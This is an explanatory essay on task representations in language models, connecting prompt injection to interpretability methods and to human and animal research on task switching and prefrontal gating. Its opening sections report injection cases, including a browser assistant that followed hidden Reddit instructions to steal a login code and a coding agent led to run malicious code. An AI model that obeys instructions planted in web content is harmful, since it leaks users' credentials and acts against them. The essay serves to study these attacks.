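# Task representations in language models and what happens to safety when they are hijacked

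## What the hypothesis says and how it can be examined

A task representation is a pattern of activity inside a language model that carries information about the task the model is doing, such as summarising, translating or answering a question. Psychologists use a related term, task set, for the state that makes a person respond to what they see according to one task rather than another. Some of the patterns researchers have found can make a model do a task that its prompt never mentions. If such patterns direct the model's later computation, an attacker who can replace one can redirect the model, which matters for safety.

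*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser maker Brave, describes a case of a redirected model. They tested Comet, Perplexity's rival browser, which has a built-in AI assistant. A user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button that asked the assistant to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The assistant followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's open Gmail account, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them. The user did nothing after the first click. Brave reported the flaw in July 2025 and published it in August, and its later tests showed that Perplexity had not fully fixed it.

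Many models resist the plain version of this attack. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The agents obeyed in at most 2% of runs, except for one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, which obeyed in 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In each successful run, the model had the user's request for a summary in its input but did something else, which raises the question of what changed inside the model.

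### How a model gets from text to output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the vectors instead of overwriting them. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe one layer as two additions:

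h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately, and Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions. The attention module consists of several parallel attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process with the longer text.

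This procedure has no separate input for the task, so the model has to work it out from the text, which may contain an instruction or only examples. Given a few pairs of words and their opposites, followed by the word "big", a capable model answers "small" without being told to find opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from its context with no change to its weights.

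Assistants and agents also mark each stretch of text with a role that names its source: system (usually the developer), user, assistant (the model's own earlier answers) or tool (web pages, files and other outside data). Ye and colleagues explain that roles should also carry authority, so that system text outranks user text and the model treats tool text as information, never as commands. But the marks are tokens in the same stream as everything else, and little else distinguishes a web page from a request. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections and hid six instructions in it. The software that extracts text from web pages dropped two of them but passed on the other four as ordinary text, because it ignores the styling that makes them invisible. The page gave a price of £52 a year, and a few lines further down the model also received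 a hidden request to tell the user that the service was free.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction, as in the Comet case. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or editing its activations, the numbers that pass through it while it runs. This requires access to the model itself.

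### Three claims

The hypothesis that links these attacks to task representations contains three claims.

The early-formation claim is that a model represents its task before it does most of the computation the task requires. "Early" can mean at a token well before the answer or in one of the lower layers, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The control claim is that this representation determines how the model processes the text that comes later. For example, the model would treat the same sentence on a web page as material to summarize under one task and as an order to follow under another.

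The replacement claim is that attacks succeed by putting a different task representation in place of the original.

A model could represent its task accurately from the first sentence onwards without ever using that representation, which would make the early-formation claim true and the control claim false. The reverse would be true if the model formed the representation only at the last token before each answer and then used it to produce the answer. The replacement claim depends on the control claim, because replacing a representation that doesn't control the model's answers wouldn't change them. But the replacement claim can be false even if the other two are true.

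One recent attack on a coding agent may be an example of that. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. The site led the agent to download an archive of encoded records. The agent refused to run the decoder that came with the archive and wrote its own, which loaded a malicious file named after a standard Python module. The agent could have been working on the user's request the whole time, with its task representation intact. Other attacks might leave the task unchanged and weaken the model's tendency to refuse, or change which role the model assigns to a piece of text.

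### Gating and fixed pushes

The control claim needs to be more exact, because a task signal can influence the output without changing how the model processes its input. Gating is control in which one signal determines how strongly another signal affects later processing. Statistically, gating is an interaction, meaning that the effect of an input on the output depends on the task state.

Let x stand for a feature of the input, c for the task state, and y for the log-odds of some output (the logarithm of the odds that the model produces it). A task signal that merely adds a fixed push towards that output gives

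y = k + ax + bc

where k, a and b are constants. The task contributes bc whatever the input, and the input has the same effect, a, under every task. Gating adds a product of the two:

y = k + ax + bc + dxc

Now the effect of the input is a + dc, which changes with the task.

Suppose x is 1 when a web page contains a command to email a file and 0 when it does not. The task state c is 1 when the model's task is to carry out instructions on the page and 0 when its task is to summarise the page. The numbers below are invented log-odds that the model sends an email.

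| | No command on page | Command on page | Effect of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push, summarising | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| Fixed push, carrying out | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Gating, summarising | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Gating, carrying out | −6 | +3 | +9 |

Under the fixed push, changing the task makes the model more likely to send emails in general, even when the page contains no command. Under gating, the task determines whether the command has any effect. An experimenter can distinguish the two by testing both tasks on a page with the command and a page without it, then subtracting the command's effect under one task from its effect under the other. In this example, the difference is 0 for the fixed push and 9 for gating.

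The choice of scale can make this test misleading. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability from about 0.2% to 1.8% if the log-odds start at −6, and from 50% to 88% if they start at 0. An effect that is additive in log-odds can therefore look like an interaction when measured in probabilities. Good performance on a task does not establish gating either. If the word "dog" already makes "chien" somewhat more likely than other French words, a signal that favours all French words equally could produce the right translation without changing how the model handles "dog".

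Transformers can gate information. An attention head's weights depend on the residual stream at the receiving position, and they scale the content from other positions. A task signal in the residual stream could therefore increase or decrease the flow of information from a web page.

### Four tools

Researchers mostly examine these questions with probing, ablation, activation patching and vector injection.

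A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as the current task, from a model's activations. If it works on new prompts, the property is decodable. But the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the property. For example, a probe for translation might only detect French words. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in their probes for roles by wrapping identical stretches of web text in the marks for five roles (the four above and the model's private reasoning), so the probes could not use the wording to identify the role. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

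Ablation removes part of a model's computation and measures how much performance drops. A researcher can replace a component's output with zeros or with its average, stop an attention head from attending to a particular token, or delete a direction that a probe has found in the residual stream. If performance drops more than it does after a random deletion of the same size, that is evidence that the model needed the missing part. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, notes that replacing outputs with zeros can produce activations unlike any the model normally has, so some of the drop may come from the unusual activations rather than from the loss of the part. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

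Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher might run a model on a request to summarise a page and again on a request to translate it, then copy the activation at one layer and one token from the translation run into the summary run. If the model starts to translate, that activation was enough to switch the task in that setting. A common measure is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

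recovery = (patched score − original score) / (other run's score − original score)

A value near 0 means the patch did little, and a value near 1 means it moved the behaviour almost all the way. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. In one of the guide's examples, one neuron's output is sufficient although three components are necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a copied activation may not fit its new context, and that the behaviour may depend on redundant circuits or on a pattern spread over many dimensions. It recommends looking for agreement between patching, ablation and tests on fresh prompts.

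Vector injection puts a chosen vector v into the residual stream, either by replacing the existing activation h or by adding to it, as in h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector may come from a prompt that demonstrates a task, from the difference between two averages, or from the weights of a probe. Injection shows that a vector can induce a behaviour. Adding a vector shifts the activation by a fixed amount at that layer, but later layers can turn this shift into gating, so the form of the intervention does not show whether the model ends up applying a fixed shift or gating.

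### Decodable information and working representations

Different tools can give conflicting results on the same model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet deleting the depth information did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Patching traced the decisive step to attention in the second layer, because patches before it restored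 nothing and patches after it restored everything. However, further interventions indicated that the models do use the depth signal in working out where the head attends.

Larger models also show the gap, though unevenly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a concept's parent category and whether editing that information changed the model's words. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, probes could often recover the category, but editing it had only a weak effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in vision transformers that count objects, where patching some middle-layer activations changed the count even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a task representation.

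*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example for tasks themselves. The researchers gave Gemma models worked examples of 14 simple tasks, such as finding opposites. A linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from activations at the letters and punctuation that set out each question and answer. The researchers then patched activations from those tokens into prompts that had no examples. For most tasks, the patches restored almost no accuracy, except at the colon immediately before the answer, where they worked well. Most positions therefore held information that identified the task but could not set it by itself. However, the researchers patched one token at one layer at a time, so they could have missed a representation spread across several tokens.

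Interpreting a successful injection requires similar care. Li and colleagues could induce a task in Qwen3 models by injecting a working vector at tokens where the models do not usually form one. This shows that those positions can pass on an injected task, but not that the models use them this way when reading an ordinary prompt. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that a direction that reliably switches refusal on or off may be only one of several structures that produce it. They add that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

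## Task sets and switch costs in people

Psychologists studied task sets for decades before anyone looked for task representations in language models, and they too had to infer an internal state from inputs and outputs. Koch, Poljac and colleagues (2018) note that the field has no strict definition of a task, though the word usually means a goal that an instruction or the person sets. For example, someone who sees the pair "G7" can classify the letter as a consonant or the digit as odd, and since the screen looks the same in both cases, the difference has to come from the person.

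### The cost of changing task

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that make people switch between tasks. Allport, Styles and Hsieh (1994) compared lists on which people did one task throughout with lists on which they alternated between two. People were slower on the alternating lists, even with a gap of 1.1 seconds between each response and the next item.

Alternating lists have a drawback, though. A person working through one has to keep two tasks ready all the time, which can slow every response whether or not the task has just changed. Psychologists call this loss the mixing cost. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, got round the problem by making people repeat each task before they changed. Participants saw a letter and a digit together and classified either the letter as a consonant or vowel, or the digit as odd or even.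 In five experiments the task changed on every second trial, so a sequence ran letter, letter, digit, digit. In a sixth it changed on every fourth trial. The order was predictable, so participants could know which task came next. Within such a sequence,

switch cost = mean response time on switch trials − mean response time on repeat trials

The switch cost was substantial when the next pair followed quickly. It fell as the gap after each response grew to 0.6 seconds, which means that people could partly prepare for the new task before they saw the next pair. Even with 1.2 seconds to prepare, a large cost remained, but only on the first trial of the new task. This remainder is called the residual switch cost, and most of the later debate is about its cause.

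### Reconfiguration or interference

Rogers and Monsell thought that people need time to reconfigure themselves when they switch tasks. To go from letters to digits, a person has to direct attention to the digit and retrieve the rule that links odd and even to the response keys. People can do some of this in advance, but on Rogers and Monsell's account the rest has to wait until the first stimulus of the new task arrives, which is why extra preparation time stops helping.

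Allport and colleagues attributed the switch cost to interference. They proposed that the previous task set stays active after the task changes, so the person takes longer to settle on one response, and they called this task-set inertia. Their best evidence came from colour words in ink of another colour, such as GREEN in red ink. People lost more time when they switched to reading the word than when they switched to naming the ink, even though reading is easier. Inertia can explain this, because people have to suppress reading to name the ink, and the suppression carries over into the next trial.

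Similarly, people who have just practised one of two tasks lose more time switching to that task than to the other. Active preparation can remove this effect, so the inertia does not simply fade with time. In Rogers and Monsell's last experiment, which used runs of four trials, the slowing was gone by the second trial, whereas gradual decay of the old task set should have left that trial somewhat slow.

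A longer wait before the next stimulus can reduce the switch cost because it gives the old task set more time to fade and the person more time to prepare. Experimenters can separate these two effects by showing a cue that names the next task. The person can't prepare before seeing the cue, so a wait before it allows only fading. Preparation after the cue cuts the switch cost sharply but does not eliminate it.

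Hubner and colleagues (2001) found evidence for reconfiguration in the residual cost. They used tasks with two components and varied how many changed from trial to trial. The residual cost was larger when both changed, and interference could not explain the difference. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) compared individuals and concluded that people with small switch costs have them mainly because they prepare efficiently.

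How people prepare is less clear. Altmann (2004), in *Advance Preparation in Task Switching*, replicated the finding that switch cost falls with longer preparation, but disputed the usual interpretation. Altmann argued that people activate the upcoming task on every trial, whether or not it differs from the last one, and need no separate switching process.

The average residual cost can also be misleading. Suppose an unprepared switch adds 200 milliseconds to the response time, and a person prepares completely on half the trials and not at all on the others. The average cost is 100 milliseconds, even though the person never partly prepares. Analyses of response-time distributions suggest that people reconfigure before the stimulus on some trials and fail to on others.

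Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) accepted parts of both explanations, attributing the switch cost to the time that reconfiguration takes and to activation and inhibition carried over from earlier tasks, some of it short-lived and some long-lasting. The cost therefore does not measure the duration of a single control process. Swainson, Prosser and Yamaguchi infer from the cost only that some aspect of the previous task must persist into the current trial. A switch cost in a language model would be at least as ambiguous, since the text of the old task is usually still in the model's context.

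### Stimuli that call up a task

Some of what persists from an earlier task is tied to particular stimuli. In *Task-switching and long-term priming*, Waszak, Hommel and Allport (2003) had people switch between naming pictures and reading the words printed on them. Switch costs were larger for stimuli that had appeared in both tasks than for those that had appeared in only one, even when more than 100 trials separated the two encounters. They concluded that a stimulus becomes bound to the task in which a person met it, and that seeing the stimulus again retrieves that task. They took this retrieval to interfere most just after a switch, while the new task set is still weak.

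General reconfiguration cannot explain this result, because the person makes the same change of task whichever picture comes next. Waszak and colleagues therefore argued that a large part of the switch cost does not measure control. They reported in *Semantic generalization of stimulus-task bindings* (2004) that the effect also spreads to stimuli with related meanings. In *Interaction of task readiness and automatic retrieval in task switching* (2005), they separated two effects of the earlier encounter. It makes the response to the distractor easier, and it makes the response to the target harder because the person previously had to ignore that target.

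A stimulus can also activate the rules of another task when the task hasn't changed. Bugg and Braver (2016) describe how people perform worse when a target brings to mind the rules of the irrelevant task. For example, if the left key means "consonant" in the letter task and "even" in the digit task, "G7" calls for the left key under one rule and the right key under the other. People respond to it more slowly than to "G8", which calls for the left key under both. According to *Goal neglect and inhibitory limitations*, a stimulus can trigger a competing task and corrupt the current task set if it is strongly associated with that other task or the person recently encountered it there.

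Interference from a competing task is the closest human parallel to prompt injection. The competing task makes people in these experiments respond more slowly, but they usually still give the right answer. A competing task can therefore be active, and measurable, without replacing the original one.

After some brain injuries, the objects in front of a person can determine what the person does. Le Gall and colleagues recount that the neurologist François Lhermitte coined the term "utilization behavior" in 1983 for patients who felt compelled to grasp and use objects in front of them, although nobody had asked them to. He attributed the behavior to frontal lobe damage. In a later study, Lhermitte and colleagues examined 35 patients who used objects, 40 who imitated the examiner, and 50 controls with other diseases. They considered imitation a milder stage of the same condition. Among 29 patients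 with damage confined to the frontal lobes, 96% showed one or both behaviors. The researchers thought that the frontal lobes normally inhibit actions that the parietal lobes prepare in response to objects, and that frontal damage removes this inhibition.

A patient may take an object placed directly in front of them as an invitation to use it. Another study avoided this problem. Its patient, who had damage low in the middle of both frontal lobes, used irrelevant objects even when he was supposed to be doing something else and nobody had drawn his attention to them. He did so most often in the short breaks between tasks, and more often during spoken tasks than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands. He seems to have been most prone to use objects when no other task was using the same abilities. It remains doubtful how specific this behaviour is to frontal damage, because one later comparison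 found no difference between patients with frontal damage, patients with temporal-lobe damage and healthy people.

### A network that does the Stroop task

Switch costs show that task sets matter, but not how they could work. In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) built a small neural network that offers a possible mechanism. The network performs the Stroop task, which Stroop introduced in 1935. In this task, people see colour words in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink colour.

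People take about 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name a colour. A conflicting word slows colour naming by roughly 100 milliseconds, and a matching word speeds it up by 20 to 50. Ink colour has almost no effect on reading. The colour does not interfere with reading even when it appears 400 milliseconds before the word, so faster processing of the word does not alone explain why it interferes with colour naming.

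The network has one pathway for colours and another for words. In each pathway, input units connect to intermediate units, which connect to two output units for the responses "red" and "green". Two more units represent the tasks of naming colours and reading words. Each task unit sends the same input to all the intermediate units in its own pathway, so it carries no information about which response is correct.

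Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words about ten times as often as on colours, to reflect people's greater practice at reading, and this made the connections in the word pathway stronger. The training never included a word and colour that conflicted. When they tested the network on such conflicts, it showed the same pattern as people. It named the ink colour correctly but slowly, and the ink colour barely affected its reading of the word.

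### How an added signal can gate

The task units only add to the input of other units, yet they change how strongly a stimulus affects those units. Each intermediate unit turns its total input n into an activity a between 0 and 1:

n = −4 + s + t

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ⁿ)

Here s is the input from the stimulus and t is the input from the task unit. The constant −4 is a bias that keeps the receiving unit nearly inactive at rest. Let the stimulus contribute 2, the strength Cohen and colleagues gave these connections before training, and let the task unit contribute 4 when it is on.

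| | No stimulus | Stimulus | Effect of stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unit off | 0.018 | 0.119 | +0.10 |
| Task unit on | 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |

The same stimulus has almost four times the effect when the task unit is on, because the curve that relates input to activity is S-shaped. The curve is nearly flat around −4 and steep around zero, so the same change in input produces a much larger change in activity near zero. The task signal moves the unit that receives it from the flat part to the steep part.

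The result depends on the choice of scale here as well. The log-odds of the unit's activity are n, and the stimulus adds 2 to n whether the task unit is on or off. But the next unit receives the activity, a. If the connection to an output unit has a strength of 5, the stimulus raises that unit's total input by 0.5 with the task unit off and by 1.9 with it on. The total input to a logistic output unit is the log-odds of its activity, so the task gates the stimulus even by the strict log-odds measure.

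The table also shows that the task signal raises the unit's activity from 0.018 to 0.50 with no stimulus present. In the full network, this increase favours neither response, because without any ink the two colour units are as active as each other, whether the task unit is on or off. Before training, red ink adds 2 to the input of one colour unit and subtracts 2 from the input of the other. With the task unit on, their activities are then 0.88 and 0.12, a difference of 0.76 in favour of red. With it off, they are 0.119 and 0.002, a difference of 0.12.

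Adding a task input can also make a unit less responsive to the stimulus. If the bias were 0 instead of −4, the stimulus alone would raise the unit's activation from 0.50 to 0.88. Adding a task input of 4 would move the unit onto the flat upper part of the curve, where the stimulus would raise its activation only from 0.982 to 0.998. The effect of an added signal depends on the unit's existing activation, which is a reason to expect that adding the same vector to a language model could have different effects in different contexts.

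The gate also lets some input through when the task units are off. After training, the word RED contributes 2.63 to its intermediate unit, and red ink contributes 2.20 to its own. With the task units off, these inputs produce activities of 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. The difference grows further along because the word pathway has stronger connections there. As a result, enough of the word's signal gets through to slow colour naming, even when the task unit for colours is fully on.

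A strong enough stimulus could produce the wrong response, not just slow the right one. A unit without task support that received an input of 6 would have an activity of 0.88, the same as a unit with task support that received an input of 2. The wrong pathway could then control the answer while the task units still represented the right task, so an outside input would have hijacked the output without replacing the task representation.

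Whether a task is strong depends on which task it competes with. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. After a day of practice, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes didn't affect naming the ink. After 20 days, this pattern had reversed. Cohen and colleagues reproduced the reversal in their network by training it more on shapes, without changing the colour pathway. The network matched people less well at five days of practice, when the two tasks interfered substantially with each other in people but only a little in the network.

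The network leaves out how a task is selected and how one trial affects the next. The experimenters turn on the correct task unit themselves and assume that some other system has already interpreted the instructions. They also reset the network after every trial, so it cannot show switch costs. Gilbert and Shallice (2002) later built a simulation that includes the binding of stimuli to tasks.

### Miller and Cohen's theory

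Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, applied the idea behind the Stroop network to the brain. They proposed that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and the means to achieve them. These patterns send bias signals to the rest of the brain, where pathways compete to control behaviour. The signals favour the pathway that suits the current goal, even when habit has made another stronger.

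Their example is a visitor to England who is about to cross a street. Looking left first is correct in most of the world, and the visitor does it automatically. To look right instead, the visitor has to keep in mind that this is England, which maintains a pattern of activity that favours looking right. If that activity subsides, the visitor is likely to look left again. With enough practice, the pathway for looking right becomes strong enough to work without it.

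On this theory, the prefrontal cortex guides the flow of information from eye to muscle without carrying it. Miller and Cohen call this role "modulatory rather than transmissive" and compare it to that of a railway switch operator, who sets the route for the trains. They cite a patient with frontal damage who, when making coffee, stirred it before adding the cream. The patient could still perform each action but did them in the wrong order. The theory also predicts that brain imaging should often show other regions active without the prefrontal cortex, as during a habitual task, but should rarely show the prefrontal cortex active without them, because it would have nothing to modulate.

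The evidence includes recordings from single neurons in monkeys, many of which respond differently to the same cue under different rules. It also includes results from the Wisconsin card sort task, in which people sort cards by shape, colour or number and the rule changes from time to time. Patients with prefrontal damage learn the first rule without much difficulty but fail to adapt when it changes.

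Miller and Cohen distinguish control through ongoing activity from control through stored connections. Activity can change quickly, which lets a person switch between known tasks without learning anything new, while stored connections change more slowly and last longer. The bindings that Waszak and colleagues found survived more than 100 trials of other work, which suggests they are stored connections. Both leftover activity and memories retrieved by a stimulus can thus interfere with a person's current task. A language model has a similar division between its activations and its weights.

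A system of this kind must keep its goal despite distractions but give it up when something more important happens. Damage to the prefrontal cortex can impair either ability, so some patients persist with an old rule and others follow whatever distracts them. Miller and Cohen suggest that the brain chemical dopamine helps determine when the goal should change by controlling how strongly new inputs affect the prefrontal cortex. Dopamine neurons fire in bursts when something unexpectedly signals a reward. For example, someone who notices a $20 bill while walking to work would get such a burst and briefly drop the current goal to pick up the money.

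This is also gating, but here the gate protects the task representation instead of the pathways it controls. This mechanism may also explain what turns on the right task unit, a question the Stroop network left open. If the same dopamine burst strengthens the connections that led to a reward, the brain could learn from experience which events should change its goal. In 2001, support for this part of the theory came largely from computer simulations showing that such learning could work. Miller and Cohen also could not fully explain how the prefrontal cortex could represent a task a person has never encountered, such as winking whenever someone says "bumblydoodle".

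## How prefrontal circuits select what a task needs

In Miller and Cohen's theory, prefrontal activity favours the pathway that suits the current goal. The theory does not specify where in the brain unneeded information is excluded. Someone judging the colour of a moving object also sees which way it moves, and the brain has to keep the motion from affecting the answer. Neuroscientists have three main accounts of how it does this.

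On the early suppression account, the brain weakens the motion signal, for instance in the visual areas, before it reaches the circuit that makes the decision. On the late selection account, colour and motion both reach that circuit at close to full strength, and the circuit's own activity determines which one affects the choice.

To describe orthogonal subspaces, researchers treat the activity of many neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a pattern of activity across the neurons, and a subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, so activity can move along one without changing its position along the other. If the colour task and the motion task use orthogonal subspaces, a circuit that reads from one is unaffected by activity in the other. The review *Continual task learning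 in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes this arrangement as a way to reduce interference between tasks.

The accounts imply different results for recordings from the decision circuit and for interventions on it.

| Account | Recordings | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Early suppression | The irrelevant feature is weak or absent | Putting the irrelevant signal directly into the circuit, past the filter, changes the choice |
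| Orthogonal subspaces | Each task has its own directions, so a classifier trained on one task fails on the other | Disabling one task's neurons or directions harms only that task |
| Late selection | Both features are strong in both tasks | The same push has a lasting effect in one task and fades in the other |

A brain could combine these mechanisms, for example by suppressing irrelevant features and also keeping tasks in separate subspaces. All three produce gating in the statistical sense, meaning that the effect of motion on the choice depends on the task, so behaviour alone does little to distinguish them.

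### Monkeys judging colour or motion

The main evidence for late selection comes from Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a patch of red and green dots moving left or right. The task changed between blocks of trials, and a mark at the centre of the screen showed which one to do. The monkeys answered by looking at a red or a green target. The strength of both features varied at random. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the irrelevant one.

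The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They pooled 388 signals from single neurons and 1,014 that each combined several neurons, most of them recorded in separate sessions. Individual neurons responded to a mixture of colour, motion, task and upcoming choice, but the researchers found a separate direction for each of these in the activity of the population.

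As a monkey watched the dots, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction, towards one target or the other. Motion and colour each also moved the activity along a direction of their own, but these effects had faded by the time the dots disappeared. Changing the task shifted all the activity to a different region of the space but hardly changed the directions for choice, motion and colour.

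The sideways pushes were also nearly as large when a feature was irrelevant. Strong motion moved the activity further in the colour task than moderate motion did in the motion task, yet only the moderate, relevant motion had much effect on the choice. Early suppression cannot easily explain this, although Mante and colleagues could not rule it out for colour in the second monkey, where the colour signal looked much like the choice signal. They also rejected two other models, one in which the task rotates the input direction and one in which it rotates the choice direction, because both directions stayed nearly fixed. A later analysis, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020), also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in prefrontal activity.

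To find out how a circuit could ignore an input it represents so strongly, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task. The network was recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another over time. It received colour, motion and a signal indicating the current task, and the researchers did not specify how to combine them. After training, its activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, except that its sideways pushes lasted as long as the input did.

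A simplified version with two numbers shows the mechanism. Let x be the position along the choice direction and y the position along the motion direction. A brief pulse of motion adds 0.5 to x and 1 to y in both tasks. Afterwards y fades, and as it fades it feeds into x:

dx/dt = ky

dy/dt = −y

By the time y has reached zero, x has changed by a further k. Suppose the pulse first moves x by 0.5 in both tasks, and k is 0.5 in the motion task and −0.5 in the colour task. The pulse then moves x by a total of 1 in the motion task, where it is relevant, and 0 in the colour task, where it is irrelevant. Once y is zero, x stays where it is, so the circuit can add up evidence from many pulses. The stable states, one for each value of x, form a line attractor.

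The final effect of a pulse i is its dot product with a selection vector s, which here is (1, k):

s·i = (1 × 0.5) + (k × 1) = 0.5 + k

The task signal changes s but not i. In the trained network, s lined up with the relevant input and was perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

### People judging trees

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, found suppression where Mante and colleagues had not. Participants looked at pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one in the garden indicated by a coloured frame. A tree's success depended on how many leaves it had in one garden and how many branches it had in the other. Participants learned these rules from rewards and penalties, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 88%. The researchers then scanned 31 of them with functional MRI,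 which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

The predictions came from small artificial networks that did a simplified version of the task. Networks that started with large random connections learned up to ten times faster and kept both features in both tasks. Networks that started with small connections learned to compress the irrelevant feature and placed the relevant features of the two tasks along orthogonal directions. These networks also handled noisy input better.

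In the scans, activity in the upper outer prefrontal cortex and parts of the cingulate and parietal cortex matched the compressed, orthogonal pattern. A classifier could reliably read a feature from these areas only when the feature was relevant, but could read it from the early visual cortex whether or not it was relevant. People whose prefrontal activity fitted the pattern more closely kept the two rules apart better in their choices (rank correlation 0.38).

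The networks compressed irrelevant features with a simple gate. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a feature f ranges from −1 to 1, and the task signal adds 1 in one garden and subtracts 1 in the other. The unit's output is then

first garden: max(0, f + 1) = f + 1

second garden: max(0, f − 1) = 0

The unit passes on the feature in the first garden and nothing in the second. This gate closes fully, unlike the one in Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network, and it developed through training instead of being set by hand. About 60% of the hidden units came to respond in only one task. When the researchers switched these units off, accuracy fell to about 70%, but it did not fall when they switched off units whose responses did not depend on the task. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment in the people who judged the trees,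 so the causal evidence for this gate comes only from the networks.

### A confound in the monkey recordings

Flesch and colleagues also applied their analysis to the recordings from Mante's monkeys. The compressed, orthogonal pattern fitted best in the first monkey, while a single feature dominated in the second. They suggested that both features are present early in a trial and that the irrelevant one fades in the second half, which would reconcile the two studies. They later corrected several figures in which they had swapped the labels for colour and motion.

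The two teams then wrote a joint note, *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), which offers another explanation for the result in monkeys. "Gated" here means that irrelevant features are suppressed. In the motion task, leftward motion always called for a look to the left. Colour did not predict the direction of the eye movement, because the red and green targets swapped sides at random. Many neurons in the frontal eye field respond strongly to the upcoming eye movement, so in the motion task an analysis can mistake that response for a response to motion.

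Suppose leftward and rightward motion differ by 1 unit of activity in both tasks, and left and right eye movements differ by 3. In the motion task, motion predicts the eye movement, so the two differences add and sorting trials by motion gives a difference of 4. In the colour task, motion does not predict the eye movement, so the same sorting gives a difference of only 1. The motion signal therefore appears three quarters weaker when motion is irrelevant, although it has not changed.

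Mante and colleagues had removed the eye-movement signal before they measured the inputs. They had also defined colour as evidence for looking left or right, whereas Flesch and colleagues defined it as red or green. Flesch, Mante and colleagues also simulated recordings from a circuit with late selection and no suppression. The analysis that had seemed to show compression gave the same result on this simulated data.

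The note concludes that the monkey recordings are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs. The human result stands because the buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" swapped places at random, which prevented the same confound. The results may differ because of the species, brain area, stimuli or recording method. The recording method could matter a good deal because the scanner took only one image every two seconds, which is too slow to show whether an irrelevant feature is present at first and then fades within a trial.

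### Changed inputs or changed dynamics

If irrelevant input does reach the prefrontal cortex, it still does not follow that the circuit discards it in the way Mante's network did. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, divided the possible mechanisms mathematically. A task has to make a feature's effect on the choice larger when the feature is relevant than when it is not. With s for the selection vector and i for the input, as before, the difference is

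s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

where a bar means the average over the two tasks and Δ the difference between them. The first term measures how far the task changes the input, and the second how far it changes the circuit's own dynamics.

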